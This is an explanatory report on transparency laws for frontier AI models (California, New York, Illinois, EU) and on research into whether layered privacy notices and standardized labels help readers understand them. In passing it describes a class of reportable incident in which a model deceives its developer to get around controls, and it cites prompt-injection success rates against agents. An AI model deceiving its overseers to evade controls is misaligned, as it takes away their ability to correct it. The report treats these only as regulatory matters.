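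A company may put all this into its system card, and the law provides no template. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Two companies can therefore comply with reports that a reader couldn't compare row by row, which is the problem Campsie and colleagues found with system cards.

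The 10²⁶ threshold is also becoming a problem because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, by Kaplan's account. California apparently didn't require transparency reports for those models, unless the statute's way of counting puts them above the threshold, but Anthropic published system cards anyway. The state's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

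Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only on release. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. The committee analysis lists dropping that requirement as one of the concessions legislators made to opponents.

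The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff who need to know. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are also exempt. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

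Few events will qualify as critical incidents. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would probably count only if it met the description of the fourth kind. From January 2027, the Office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If there have been only one or two, readers will probably learn little from it.

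SB 53 also allows companies to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the company must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Like METR's notice about its redactions, this description lets readers know that something is missing, but it leaves open whether anybody can check the missing text.

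In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, though these recommendations would not reduce the demands on either company.

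### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied the template. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) called the remaining differences between the New York and California laws "minor but meaningful". Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026.

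All three laws combine public transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The three states use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The main differences, drawn from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

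| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
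| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

KPMG finds that large developers must send summaries about internal use to the state under all three laws. It lists specific exemptions from public records laws in California and Illinois but none in New York.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. California's bill once had an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but legislators removed it. *Show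 Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a layered document. A busy reader gets the summary, a sceptical one can go on to the redacted report, and a complete version underlies both. But the NYU center points out that the auditor checks a company against the company's own standards. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass, and someone who read only the summary might think the auditor had found the model safe.

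A December 2025 executive order aims to limit state AI laws that the White House considers excessive. In August 2026, KPMG said it was still unclear whether anyone would use the order to challenge these three state laws.

### Who gets what

In the table below, the American entries describe California's law unless they name another state.

| Reader | Document | Trigger | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
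| Anyone | Transparency report | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Public, with explained redactions |
| Anyone | Summary of the EU Model Report | Where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Public, with sensitive details removed |
| Anyone | Illinois audit summary and redacted report | Yearly, from 2028 | Public; the company keeps the full version |
| Downstream provider in the EU | Its column of the Model Documentation Form | Release; answers to further questions within 14 days | Subject to confidentiality safeguards |
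| AI Office | Its column of the form | Its own request | Confidential |
| AI Office | Model Report | Release of a model with systemic risk | Confidential |
| National authority in the EU | Its column of the form | A request through the AI Office | Confidential |
| Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Exempt from public records law |
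| Office of Emergency Services | Critical incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Exempt from public records law |
| Legislature and governor | Annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | Anonymized and aggregated |

The laws give regulators the most information, because regulators have to enforce them. Deployers are reasonably well served in Europe, where they can question a supplier and report problems to the AI Office. In the US they get what the public gets, plus whatever they can negotiate. Thompson Coburn, a law firm advising business customers on the Illinois law, recommends using the transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures when choosing a vendor. This is sensible, but those documents are about weapons and loss of control, so they won't help much in choosing a model for customer service.

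These laws are little use to an ordinary user with an everyday question, because no company has to tell users how often its chatbot makes things up or how sure it sounds when it does. Users can read the transparency report, which covers languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks. In the EU, the AI Act also entitles them to know that they are talking to a machine.

The other reader these laws leave out is the auditor or researcher whom no company has hired. Illinois gives auditors a role, but the company picks and pays them. An outsider who doubts a number in a system card can write to the contact address in the transparency report, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to reply.

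## Do layered notices help people understand?

Illinois won't require layered audit reports until 2028, so the best evidence on layering comes from privacy notices. Companies have published layered privacy notices since 2003, and researchers have tested whether people understand them. Readers can answer questions as accurately from a layered notice as from the full text, and more quickly, if the first page contains the answer in words they recognize. Otherwise, many readers seem to stop at the first page and get the answer wrong.

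### A law firm's idea

The Center for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton & Williams, started its notices project in 2001 because of "public dismay" with companies' privacy notices. Its director, Abrams (2006), explained in *Layering Notices* that a notice has to define in detail what a company collects and why, and also be easy for ordinary people to understand, and that it is hard to do both. The Center proposed three layers: a three-line notice for small screens, a condensed notice under six headings, and the complete text.

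Privacy commissioners endorsed layered notices at a conference in Sydney in 2003. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group on data protection in the EU, followed in November 2004. In its opinion, *Avis sur «Dispositions davantage harmonisées en matière d’informations»* (2004), the group accepted that companies could show customers a short, incomplete notice as long as all the layers together met the legal requirements.

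A guide for businesses by the Center for Information Policy Leadership (2007) mostly described evidence about what people liked and trusted, although it promised that "all parties win" with layered notices. Consumers in four places preferred the condensed notice to longer ones, and the US Postal Service adopted the format after it scored highest in a survey of public trust. The Working Party cited research by Microsoft's MSN in Germany and Hong Kong that also found people preferred layers. None of these findings shows that readers understood more, and companies have an obvious reason to like a format that increases trust, whether or not it increases understanding.

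The guide did have a good rule for the condensed notice, which was to include anything people wouldn't reasonably expect. The Center warned that disclosing such things only in the full notice might look like "deliberate deception" in some jurisdictions.

European regulators have continued to recommend layering. In its later guidelines on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, the Article 29 Working Party recommended layered notices to avoid "information fatigue", with the complete text also available in one place. According to Hunton & Williams' *Article 29 Working Party Published Guidelines on Transparency under the GDPR*, the first layer should cover the uses of data that affect people most. Testing designs on users is optional under the guidelines, which say only that companies "may wish to" do it.

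### Six policies in three formats

The most direct test is *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009). It used the privacy policies of Disney, Microsoft, Nextag, IBM, Walmart and O'Reilly, with each company's name replaced by "Acme". All six policies appeared as ordinary prose and as a standardized report, which describes every company's practices in the same short, bulleted format. Only Microsoft and IBM had layered notices, so the researchers wrote a third for O'Reilly by following the Center's instructions, which brought the total to 15 versions.

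They randomly assigned each of 749 people to one version, about 50 per version, and asked four questions:

1. Does the website use cookies?
2. Is there a link to a form for leaving the email marketing list?
3. May the company share your email address with another company that might send you marketing?
4. May the company use your phone number for telemarketing?

Readers could answer yes, no or "does not say", so guessing would get about 33 percent right. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average time. Where McDonald and colleagues gave no average for a format, the figure is the average of its versions, weighted by the number of readers.

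| Question | Ordinary prose | Layered notice | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 94%, 2.5 min | 78%, 2.3 min | 95%, 2.1 min |
| Opt-out link | 56%, 5.4 min | 47%, 4.0 min | 75%, 4.2 min |
| Sharing email | 61%, 5.3 min | 57%, 4.8 min | 60%, 5.4 min |
| Telemarketing | 39%, 8.2 min | 28%, 5.7 min | 61%, 5.5 min |

Readers of layered notices answered every question faster than readers of prose, but they were less accurate. On the email sharing question, the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance. On the telemarketing question, readers of the layered notice finished two and a half minutes sooner than readers of prose, but were slightly less accurate than if they had guessed. Readers of the standardized report were about as fast as readers of the layered notice and more than twice as accurate, partly because only the standardized report required companies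 to state whether they telemarket.

Easier prose didn't help much. Disney's policy had the worst reading-ease score and O'Reilly's the best, but people did better on the email question with Disney's (64 percent against 55 percent, across all formats). McDonald and colleagues suspect that all six policies were too difficult for the differences between them to matter.

### Why people went wrong

The cookie question was the easiest of the four. Every full policy used the word "cookie", so readers could search for it without knowing what a cookie was. IBM's short notice mentioned only that people could turn off cookies in their browser, and the rest of the answer was one click away. Of the people given the short notice, 69 percent answered correctly, compared with 86 percent of those given IBM's full prose policy. McDonald and colleagues concluded that few people went beyond the first page, and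 the telemarketing answers also suggested this.

The researchers inferred this from the answers and did not report click data. The inference fits their earlier experience with the standardized report, whose real version puts the most important information at the top, with links that expand the details. People rarely expanded them, so for the experiment the researchers removed the layers and put everything on one flat page. That format did best.

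The opt-out question shows how much depends on the first page:

| Company | Opt-out on the first page | Correct with layers | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A link labeled only "Web form" | 18% | 33% |
| IBM | No link | 19% | 29% |
| O'Reilly | Explicit opt-out text | 92% | 93% |

People were as accurate with O'Reilly's layered notice as with its full policy, and they took 2.2 minutes instead of 3.4. Microsoft's first page also had a link to the right form, but readers had to click it to find out what it was for. So the first page has to contain the answer, and readers have to be able to recognize it as the answer to their question.

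(IBM's 19 percent is harder to interpret. The correct answer was that there was no link, and somebody who ticked "does not say" may have meant the same thing but was marked wrong.)

People didn't seem to notice that they were missing anything. They rated the layered notices 4.8 out of 7 for being easier to understand than most policies, and the other two formats 4.4. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051), so it is only suggestive. More worryingly, readers of all three formats felt about equally confident that they had understood, although their accuracy differed a lot. McDonald and colleagues warned that a layered notice "effectively hides information and reduces transparency" unless the company can fit every topic its users care about on one page.

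### How far to trust the result

The comparison with prose is weaker than the averages suggest, because the layered notices came from three companies and the prose policies from six. For the three companies that had both, about 35 percent of prose readers answered the telemarketing question correctly, against 28 percent of layered-notice readers. With groups of around 160, that difference could easily be due to chance. When McDonald and colleagues also accepted "does not say" as correct, the differences between formats on telemarketing were no longer statistically significant.

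The cookie result is more reliable. Among the same three companies, about 95 percent of people who read the prose notices answered the cookie question correctly, compared with 78 percent of those who read the layered ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The best-supported finding is therefore that layering made an easy question harder. The evidence that it made hard questions even harder is weaker.

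The researchers recruited people through Craigslist and personal networks in 2008 and offered them a chance to win a $75 gift certificate. These people may not resemble internet users in general, and they certainly don't resemble a bank's procurement team. They had little at stake, which could explain why they didn't click through. But they were asked to find specific answers, and someone who comes across a notice while shopping has even less reason to look further.

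Each person also saw only one policy. A fixed format might help more when people compare several companies or learn over the years where each topic appears. This limitation probably put the standardized report at a greater disadvantage than the layered notices, which have free-form text under each heading.

### How short is too short?

If people stop at the first page, a company has to decide what to put there. One option is to leave out what readers already know. Gluck, Schaub and colleagues tested this in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2016), using privacy notices for a fitness wristband.

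The slides in *The future of disclosures?* (2016), from a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, describe the method. The researchers first asked 70 people how likely the device was to collect or share various kinds of information, mixing real practices with invented ones. Most people expected it to count steps, but fewer knew how long the company kept their data. The researchers used the answers to make three notices. The full one listed every practice, the medium one dropped those that more than 85 percent of people had expected, and the short one dropped those that more than 70 percent had expected. They then tested the notices on 400 people, some of whom saw no notice.

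All the notices helped compared with no notice. The medium notice did about as well as the full one, but awareness fell significantly with the short one. Gluck and colleagues reported that removing expected practices from a notice sometimes made people less aware of those practices without making them more aware of the rest. A likely reason is that people assumed the company didn't do what the notice left out. Each section of the short notice directed readers to the privacy website for further practices, but this evidently didn't prevent the drop in awareness.

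Readers spent between 20 and 60 seconds on the notice, whatever its length. Florian Schaub took this to mean that notices should probably be even shorter (workshop transcript, FTC 2016). The results don't clearly support that. Readers of the short notice didn't remember the remaining information better, as they should have if they had used the spare time to study it.

At the same workshop, Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University described a more encouraging way to shorten a document. Her team took a 17-page consent form for an asthma drug trial, split it into four parts and asked 118 people with asthma to mark the sentences that mattered to their decision. The team then built a much shorter form from the sentences most of them marked. The new form gave more space to immediate risks and less to assurances about privacy. Finally, the researchers checked it against official standards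 and put back a few required items that patients had skipped.

They randomly assigned 76 other patients to the short form, a video of the same text or the original. Knowledge scores were about the same in all three groups, and patients found the new versions more engaging. With only about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of knowledge. A company that runs clinical trials also helped fund it. But the method is sensible, because Krishnamurti's team kept what readers needed for a decision and had experts check for gaps, whereas the wristband team cut what readers already knew.

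### Better links and better timing

The most recent experiment complicates the claim that readers stop at the first layer. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) built a page that shows the full policy on the left and an animated explanation on the right. As the reader scrolls, the animation moves to the next point and the page highlights the matching clause in the policy. They compared this page with the plain text, an interactive chart and two versions of a privacy label, which is a table of what a company collects and shares. One version of the label had a link to the full policy underneath.

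After exclusions, 454 people in the UK each studied either OpenAI's or TikTok's policy in one format for at least 90 seconds. They then answered eight true-or-false questions and could reopen the document while doing so.

| Format | Correct answers | Average time on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 78.1% | 279 seconds |
| Label with link to full policy | 75.6% | 281 seconds |
| Scroll-driven page | 75.5% | 239 seconds |
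| Plain text | 73.6% | 245 seconds |
| Interactive chart | 72.7% | 328 seconds |

Of the people who had a link to the full policy, 90 percent opened it at least once, so readers don't always stop at the first layer. But opening the policy doesn't seem to have helped, since people with the link scored no better than people with the label alone. (They scored slightly lower, but Méndez and Such compared each format only with the scroll-driven page, so that difference may be chance.) The two groups also spent almost exactly the same time on the questions, which suggests that many people with the link glanced at the policy and went back to the table.

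These people were more likely to click than those in the 2008 experiment because the researchers paid them a fixed fee, made them wait 90 seconds and dropped those who failed attention checks. A deployer with a contract to sign may well be this diligent, but she would still land at the top of a long document with no indication of where to look. Méndez and Such recommend showing the relevant excerpt beside the summary instead of linking to a separate page.

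Their scroll-driven page does this. People rated it half a point clearer than plain text on a five-point scale and said it took less mental effort, but their answers weren't reliably more accurate. This is a milder version of the problem with layered notices. The format felt clearer without reliably improving understanding, but it didn't make people more confident in their answers than plain text did.

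Hiding details can also reduce trust. Readers of the labels had to hover over each cell to see the policy's wording, and one complained that it "felt like it was trying to hide things".

The company affected whether people answered correctly far more than the format did. The odds of a correct answer were almost five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's, although TikTok's is more than twice as long. Part of this gap may come from the questions, since the same statement could be true of one company and false of the other. Still, the result suggests that a new format can't do much to make a vague text easier to understand.

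Another approach is to change when people see the information. Schaub and colleagues recommended "just-in-time" notices, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2016), so that an app would ask about a person's location only when it needed it. They were making a recommendation rather than reporting a test, but some evidence supports it. At the FTC workshop, Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, said most people had barely noticed the permissions screens shown when they installed an Android app, mistaking them for a license agreement and clicking through.

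Constant reminders aren't practical either. Egelman's team gave modified phones to 36 people and counted 213 requests for sensitive data per hour. In a later study of 133 people, the answers people gave the first time an app requested a type of data matched what they wanted on later occasions about 80 percent of the time. A system that learned from each person's behavior cut errors from about 19 to 13 percent with roughly the same number of prompts, and to 4 percent with twice as many. These studies measured whether the phone did what people wanted, not whether people understood the requests. Even so, they support showing a few well-chosen warnings at the moment of a decision. A deployer, for example, might see a warning about hijacking when she first lets an agent operate a computer.

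### From six headings to hundreds of findings

Privacy notices are well suited to layering. Abrams advised that people can't understand a notice with more than seven topics, and the condensed notice has six headings. Readers' questions are also predictable, since most people want to know what a company collects, who gets it and how to say no. The answers don't change much from year to year. Even so, two of the three layered notices did badly on the basic question of how to leave a mailing list.

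A system card is much harder to summarize. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has seven main areas, but each contains many separate findings. If a card has 300 findings and the summary has room for 30, somebody has to choose the right 30 for readers with very different problems. The most important finding may also concern something nobody asked about when the previous model came out. And the findings are rarely yes-or-no answers. For example, the success rate of attacks on Haiku 5.5 varied widely with the task.

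Omitting a risk from the first page of AI documentation can probably mislead readers too. A business that reads a summary that doesn't mention hijacked agents may assume there is no problem, just as readers of the shortest wristband notice became less aware of what it left out. A general line such as "see the full system card for details" is unlikely to fix this, because that notice had a similar line in every section. A specific entry might work better, such as "Attacks on agents that operate a computer: 24.4 percent succeeded within 15 attempts", with a link to the exact passage. None of these experiments tested such an entry, but O'Reilly's notice shows that people can use a first page that answers their question explicitly.

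Model documentation also has this wording problem. People who wanted to leave a mailing list didn't recognize "Web form", and a shop owner who worries that strangers could take over her customer-service bot may not look under "prompt injection".

It's less clear that deployers, auditors and regulators tend to stop early, because they read these documents as part of their job, and an auditor is expected to read past the executive summary. Chatbot users are much more like the people in these studies, and a short first page also seems most attractive for them.

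These experiments also tested only whether readers understood what they read. On such a test, a reader who correctly reported Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Opus 5.5 would score full marks even with no idea whether the rating was justified.

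## Do standard tables and labels work better?

Cranor (2012), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, reports that in her team's user tests, readers of layered notices didn't know where to look for a fact and often couldn't tell when they needed to click through to the full policy for something the first page had left out. She blames the freedom companies had over that page. The headings were standard, but each company decided what to put under them and how to word it.

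A standardized table takes away most of a company's freedom to choose how it presents information. In large experiments, these tables have usually helped people understand and compare companies' practices. They have had less effect on what people choose, and an attractive table can lead people to trust a company more than they should.

### Three banks in a shopping mall

American banks must send their customers privacy notices, and the usual ones were hard to understand. Seven federal agencies sponsored a replacement, and *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) compares it with three alternatives.

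Interviewers in shopping malls in Baltimore, Dallas, Detroit, Los Angeles and Springfield, Massachusetts, showed 1,032 people notices from three fictitious banks. Mars Bank shared the least customer information and offered no opt-outs, since there was little to opt out of. Neptune Bank shared the most and offered the most opt-outs, but it still shared more than the others after a customer had used all of them. Mercury Bank was in between. Each person saw only one of four formats:

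- **Table:** a row for each reason a bank might share information, with columns for whether this bank does so and whether the customer can limit it.
- **Prose:** the same notice, with a bulleted list in place of the table.
- **Sample clauses:** short stock paragraphs that the agencies had written for banks to use.
- **Usual notice:** a composite of what banks were sending at the time, which opened by assuring customers that their information was secure.

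People compared two banks at a time with both notices in front of them. The interviewers told them to assume the banks offered identical products and interest rates, then asked which they would choose and why. People showed their understanding most clearly when they chose the bank that shared less and gave a correct reason based on its sharing.

| | Table | Prose | Sample clauses | Usual notice |
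|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reason, first pair of banks | 40.6% | 21.1% | 25.9% | 12.0% |
| Correct reason, second pair | 37.0% | 24.9% | 26.6% | 10.9% |
| Reason not based on the notice, first pair | 16.5% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 29.8% |

The gap between the table and the prose is the most informative result, because those two notices had the same content and were about the same length. Replacing a list with a table nearly doubled the share of people who could justify their choice on the first pair, but most readers of the table still couldn't.

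The interviewers also asked four factual questions about each pair. Levy and Hastak gave one point for a right answer, took one away for a wrong answer and gave nothing for "don't know". Adding up the two pairs gives a score from −2 to 2.

| Question | Table | Prose | Sample clauses | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank collects more? | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Which bank shares more? | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
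| Which bank lets you limit sharing or opt out? | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Which bank shares more after you opt out of everything you can? | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The last question was the hardest, because people had to combine several facts. Someone guessing among the three answers (one bank, the other, or both equally) would average about −0.7. Readers of the prose and the sample clauses scored little better than that, and readers of the usual notice scored worse. Readers of the table clearly beat guessing, but gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

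Many people probably mistook opt-outs for a sign that a bank protected their information. Some of those who picked a bank that shared more said they chose it because it offered more opt-outs. Only 17 percent of this group liked the idea of banks sharing their information with outside companies, compared with 32 percent of the others who picked a bank that shared more. Levy and Hastak concluded that the people who cited opt-outs may have thought they were choosing the bank that shared less. A reader of a system card could make a similar mistake about safeguards. A company may list many of them because its model is especially dangerous without them.

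### Where the table lost

People who saw the table did badly on the question about which bank let customers opt out. Nearly all the mistakes concerned Mars, which had no opt-outs. Levy and Hastak suspect that people took "limit or opt out" to mean choosing a bank that shares little. The usual notice and the sample clauses used the term "opt-out" and made its meaning clear, while the table and the prose version never used it. Levy and Hastak proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the finding that more educated people did better on this question and on none of the other three.

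The table also did worse when people had to find out how to contact the bank. On average, 76 percent of people who read the sample clauses identified each of the two contact methods, compared with 58 percent of those who read the table. This is probably because the sample clauses were shorter, with 5 to 10 inches of text compared with 15 to 20 for the table notices. A single fact is easier to find in a short document, even if that document is worse for comparing companies.

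Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice* (2009) describes how the agencies responded with a revised form that fitted on two sides of a single sheet. One draft put the opt-out instructions inside the table, next to each kind of sharing that a customer could limit. Another put them in a separate box below, headed "To limit our sharing". People preferred the box because it was explicit and less cluttered. But the designers tested the revisions on just seven people over two weeks, which is enough to reveal a confusing heading but not to show whether the poor opt-out score had improved.

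People's opinions wouldn't have identified the best format either. Levy and Hastak found no difference between the four formats in how easy people said the notices were to read, compare or search. Readers of the usual notice were about as satisfied as readers of the table, although far fewer could give a correct reason for their choice. A company that tests its documentation by asking customers whether it is clear could easily keep the worst version.

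### What a "no" tells the reader

Levy and Hastak say the table succeeded because it listed every way a bank might share information. In the test notice for Mars, for example, the row for joint marketing with other financial companies had "No" in the first column and "We don't share" in the second.

Most people don't know what banks do with customer information, so if a notice lists three kinds of sharing, they can't tell whether three is a lot. They can judge this better if the notice shows those three in a list of all the possible kinds. They can also see which kinds of sharing the bank refrains from, whereas the usual notice described only what the bank did.

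Fixed rows also make omissions visible. If free-form text doesn't mention a practice, that could mean that the company doesn't do it, that the company does it but would rather not say so, or that the writer didn't think of it. In a table, the company has to write "yes", write "no" or leave the row blank.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody in the experiment saw a table that listed only a bank's actual practices. The complete list may have helped, or people may find grids easier to compare than bullets.

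The account does fit Anthropic's Hub entry for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves out the refusal rate. A deployer has no reason to notice the omission, but if every entry had a row called "Harmful coding requests refused", Anthropic would have to fill it in or leave a blank that a customer could ask about.

A table can only expose omissions from its own rows, though, so a lot depends on who writes them. One example is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard format finished in 2002 that websites used to encode their privacy policies so that browsers could read them. Cranor, who wrote a book about P3P, thinks its categories lasted fairly well. The working group included precise location before many websites asked for it, but didn't foresee how much people would share with each other on social networks. A table for AI models would probably become outdated faster, as the gaps in the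 EU's Model Documentation Form suggest.

P3P also had a short version for cookies, which forced companies to give misleading answers. Suppose a website shared anonymous information about its visitors' preferences but kept their contact details private. The short version couldn't separate the two, so the website had to declare that it shared both. A single row for prompt injection would be similarly misleading, because the risk for a model like Claude Haiku 5.5 depends heavily on the task. Prompt injection needs at least one row for each kind of task.

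Standard wording alone isn't enough either. Schwarcz et al. (2026) gave people excerpts from the dominant standard-form homeowners insurance policy and asked what it covered. Reading the text improved their understanding only moderately in some scenarios and made them less accurate in others. The excerpts were ordinary legal prose, which many people struggle to read however many insurers use it.

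### A nutrition label for privacy

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used P3P to build a "nutrition label" for website privacy. Their first attempt put the entire P3P vocabulary into one grid. Cranor, who worked on the project, said it overwhelmed people. McDonald and colleagues noted that this kind of grid, with its icons and colors, did not improve comprehension.

So the team cut it down, with help from five focus groups of 7 to 11 people. *Thesis Defense Slides* (Kelley, 2012) shows the later design, which has ten rows for kinds of information, such as health, location and purchases, and columns for what the company does with the information and who else gets it. Each cell has one of four standard symbols, and the intensity of color across the page gives a rough first impression of the policy.

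The smaller grid shows less detail because the team merged some rows. Political and religious affiliations, for example, share a row with a person's other preferences. Cranor concedes that somebody might care deeply about only one kind of information in a merged row, but she thinks the extra detail is usually unnecessary.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 764 people, who each saw one of five formats and used it to find facts and compare companies:

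| Format | Layout | Standardized? |
|---|---|---|
| Full label | Table | Yes |
| Short label | Table | Yes |
| Short text | Text | Yes |
| Full policy | Text | No |
| Layered notice | Table with text | No |

Kelley reports that the standardized formats outperformed both the full policy and the layered notice. This is the second experiment in which a layered notice did worse than a standardized format, and this time one of the standardized formats that did better was plain text. Kelley credits the consistent structure, the standard terms with definitions, and the clear labeling of information that a company does not collect or use. People also liked the standardized formats more, and one described the full policy as "torture to read and understand".

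The short text worked well, whereas prose did much worse than a table in the bank experiment. Differences between the studies may explain this, since the bank's prose notice was as long as its table and people had to justify a choice between banks as well as find facts. This suggests that short, consistent wording is often enough for looking something up, while a table is more useful for comparing two companies.

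Labels have been less successful in real app stores. *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 24 iPhone users, which revealed misunderstandings of the privacy labels Apple introduced with iOS 14. Fixed rows also make omissions visible only if readers see the rows. Google's version for Android folds details under headings that people have to expand, and in interviews most users missed critical information because they left the headings closed.

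### Why better understanding may not change choices

A person can understand a label and still make the same choice. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) provides the best-known evidence. It tested two popular ways of simplifying a privacy notice, best-practice formatting and a warning label. Neither had much effect on people's willingness to disclose personal information. But the simplified notices also did little to improve comprehension, so the experiment can't show that people understood the risk and disclosed anyway.

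App stores give a better view of the gap between knowing and choosing. Kelley's team built a simulated store and added a checklist called "Privacy Facts" to each app's main page, directly above the reviews. Other people saw the usual Android arrangement, in which a permissions screen appeared only after they had tapped to download. Cranor (2012), in *Privacy Tool User Studies*, explains that people were choosing apps for a friend. Each choice was between two apps, one of which asked for less access to the phone. The online version of the study had these results:

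| Kind of app | Chose the less intrusive app, with checklist | With usual permissions screen |
|---|---|---|
| Word game | 61% | 40% |
| Calorie tracking | 73% | 57% |
| Twitter | 52% | 26% |
| Document scanning | 61% | 72% |
| Streaming music | 28% | 18% |
| Flight tracking | 36% | 39% |

The average across the six choices was 52 percent with the checklist and 42 percent without it. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it wasn't consistent, and the result for document scanning was lower with the checklist. In the streaming category, one app had a famous brand and 50 million downloads, and the flight trackers differed in their star ratings. According to Cranor, the label influenced most people when all else was equal, but major brands and star ratings influenced them more.

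The interviewers in the bank study told people to assume that price and quality were the same, which is rarely true of real choices. The assumption was sensible for measuring understanding, but a real customer might understand the table perfectly and still pick Neptune because it has a branch nearby. A deployer choosing between AI models has even more to consider, including price, speed, coding ability and the software she already uses. A good table of safety results would most likely affect her decision when two models were otherwise close.

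People also need to believe there is a difference to find. In the bank study, participants tended to agree that most banks share information in very similar ways, whichever format they had just read. Some of Kelley's interviewees thought their information was "already out there", and others assumed Android or Google was protecting them.

People also may not look at a label at all. In the laboratory version of the app study, four of the ten people with the usual permissions screen never opened it while choosing six apps. The average viewing time was about three seconds. The checklist avoided this problem because it was on a page people were already reading.

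Simple privacy ratings influenced what people bought in an experiment that Cranor describes. Her group had 89 people use a shopping search engine to buy two items with their own credit cards, and arranged the prices so that the websites with the best privacy policies were the most expensive. Without privacy information, most people bought from the cheapest sites. When each site had a five-point privacy rating, a significant number paid extra for better privacy, especially for an item that people might prefer to buy discreetly. The ratings had the most influence when they appeared in the search results, before anyone had visited a shop.

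Those shoppers saw a comparison while they were choosing and could select a better option with one click. A patient using a hospital's chatbot has no such choice, because the hospital picked the model months ago. Even an excellent label would not let her switch models, but it might persuade her to check an answer with a nurse.

According to Cranor, most studies of America's mandatory nutrition labels found small effects, but the labels were particularly useful to people on a diet. They also gave journalists the figures they needed to write about unhealthy food. Standard tables for AI models might similarly help procurement teams and reporters, even if most users ignore them.

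### Attractive designs and misplaced trust

Good design can also lead people to trust a less trustworthy company. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, showed 564 people pairs of privacy policies and asked which website they would trust or do business with. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

Waldman found that when two privacy policies promised the same things, more than five times as many people trusted the one with a chart as trusted the traditional one. Modern type and generous spacing had an advantage of more than eight to one. When Waldman gave the attractive design to the company with worse practices, 43 percent of people trusted its colorful policy with "wildly invasive" practices, while 39 percent trusted a plain policy that promised to ask before sharing data.

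The content also affected people's judgments. When both policies had the same dull design and their practices differed the most, 68 percent could identify the more protective one. But for many people, an attractive design was enough to outweigh that difference.

Knowing more about privacy policies didn't seem to protect people. Waldman found that age, education and knowledge of the law didn't predict who would be misled by the attractive policy. He admits that this test was weak, since only 69 people had answered all the knowledge questions correctly. The survey was also limited because it measured stated trust in pictures of policies, and the people answering had no data of their own at risk.

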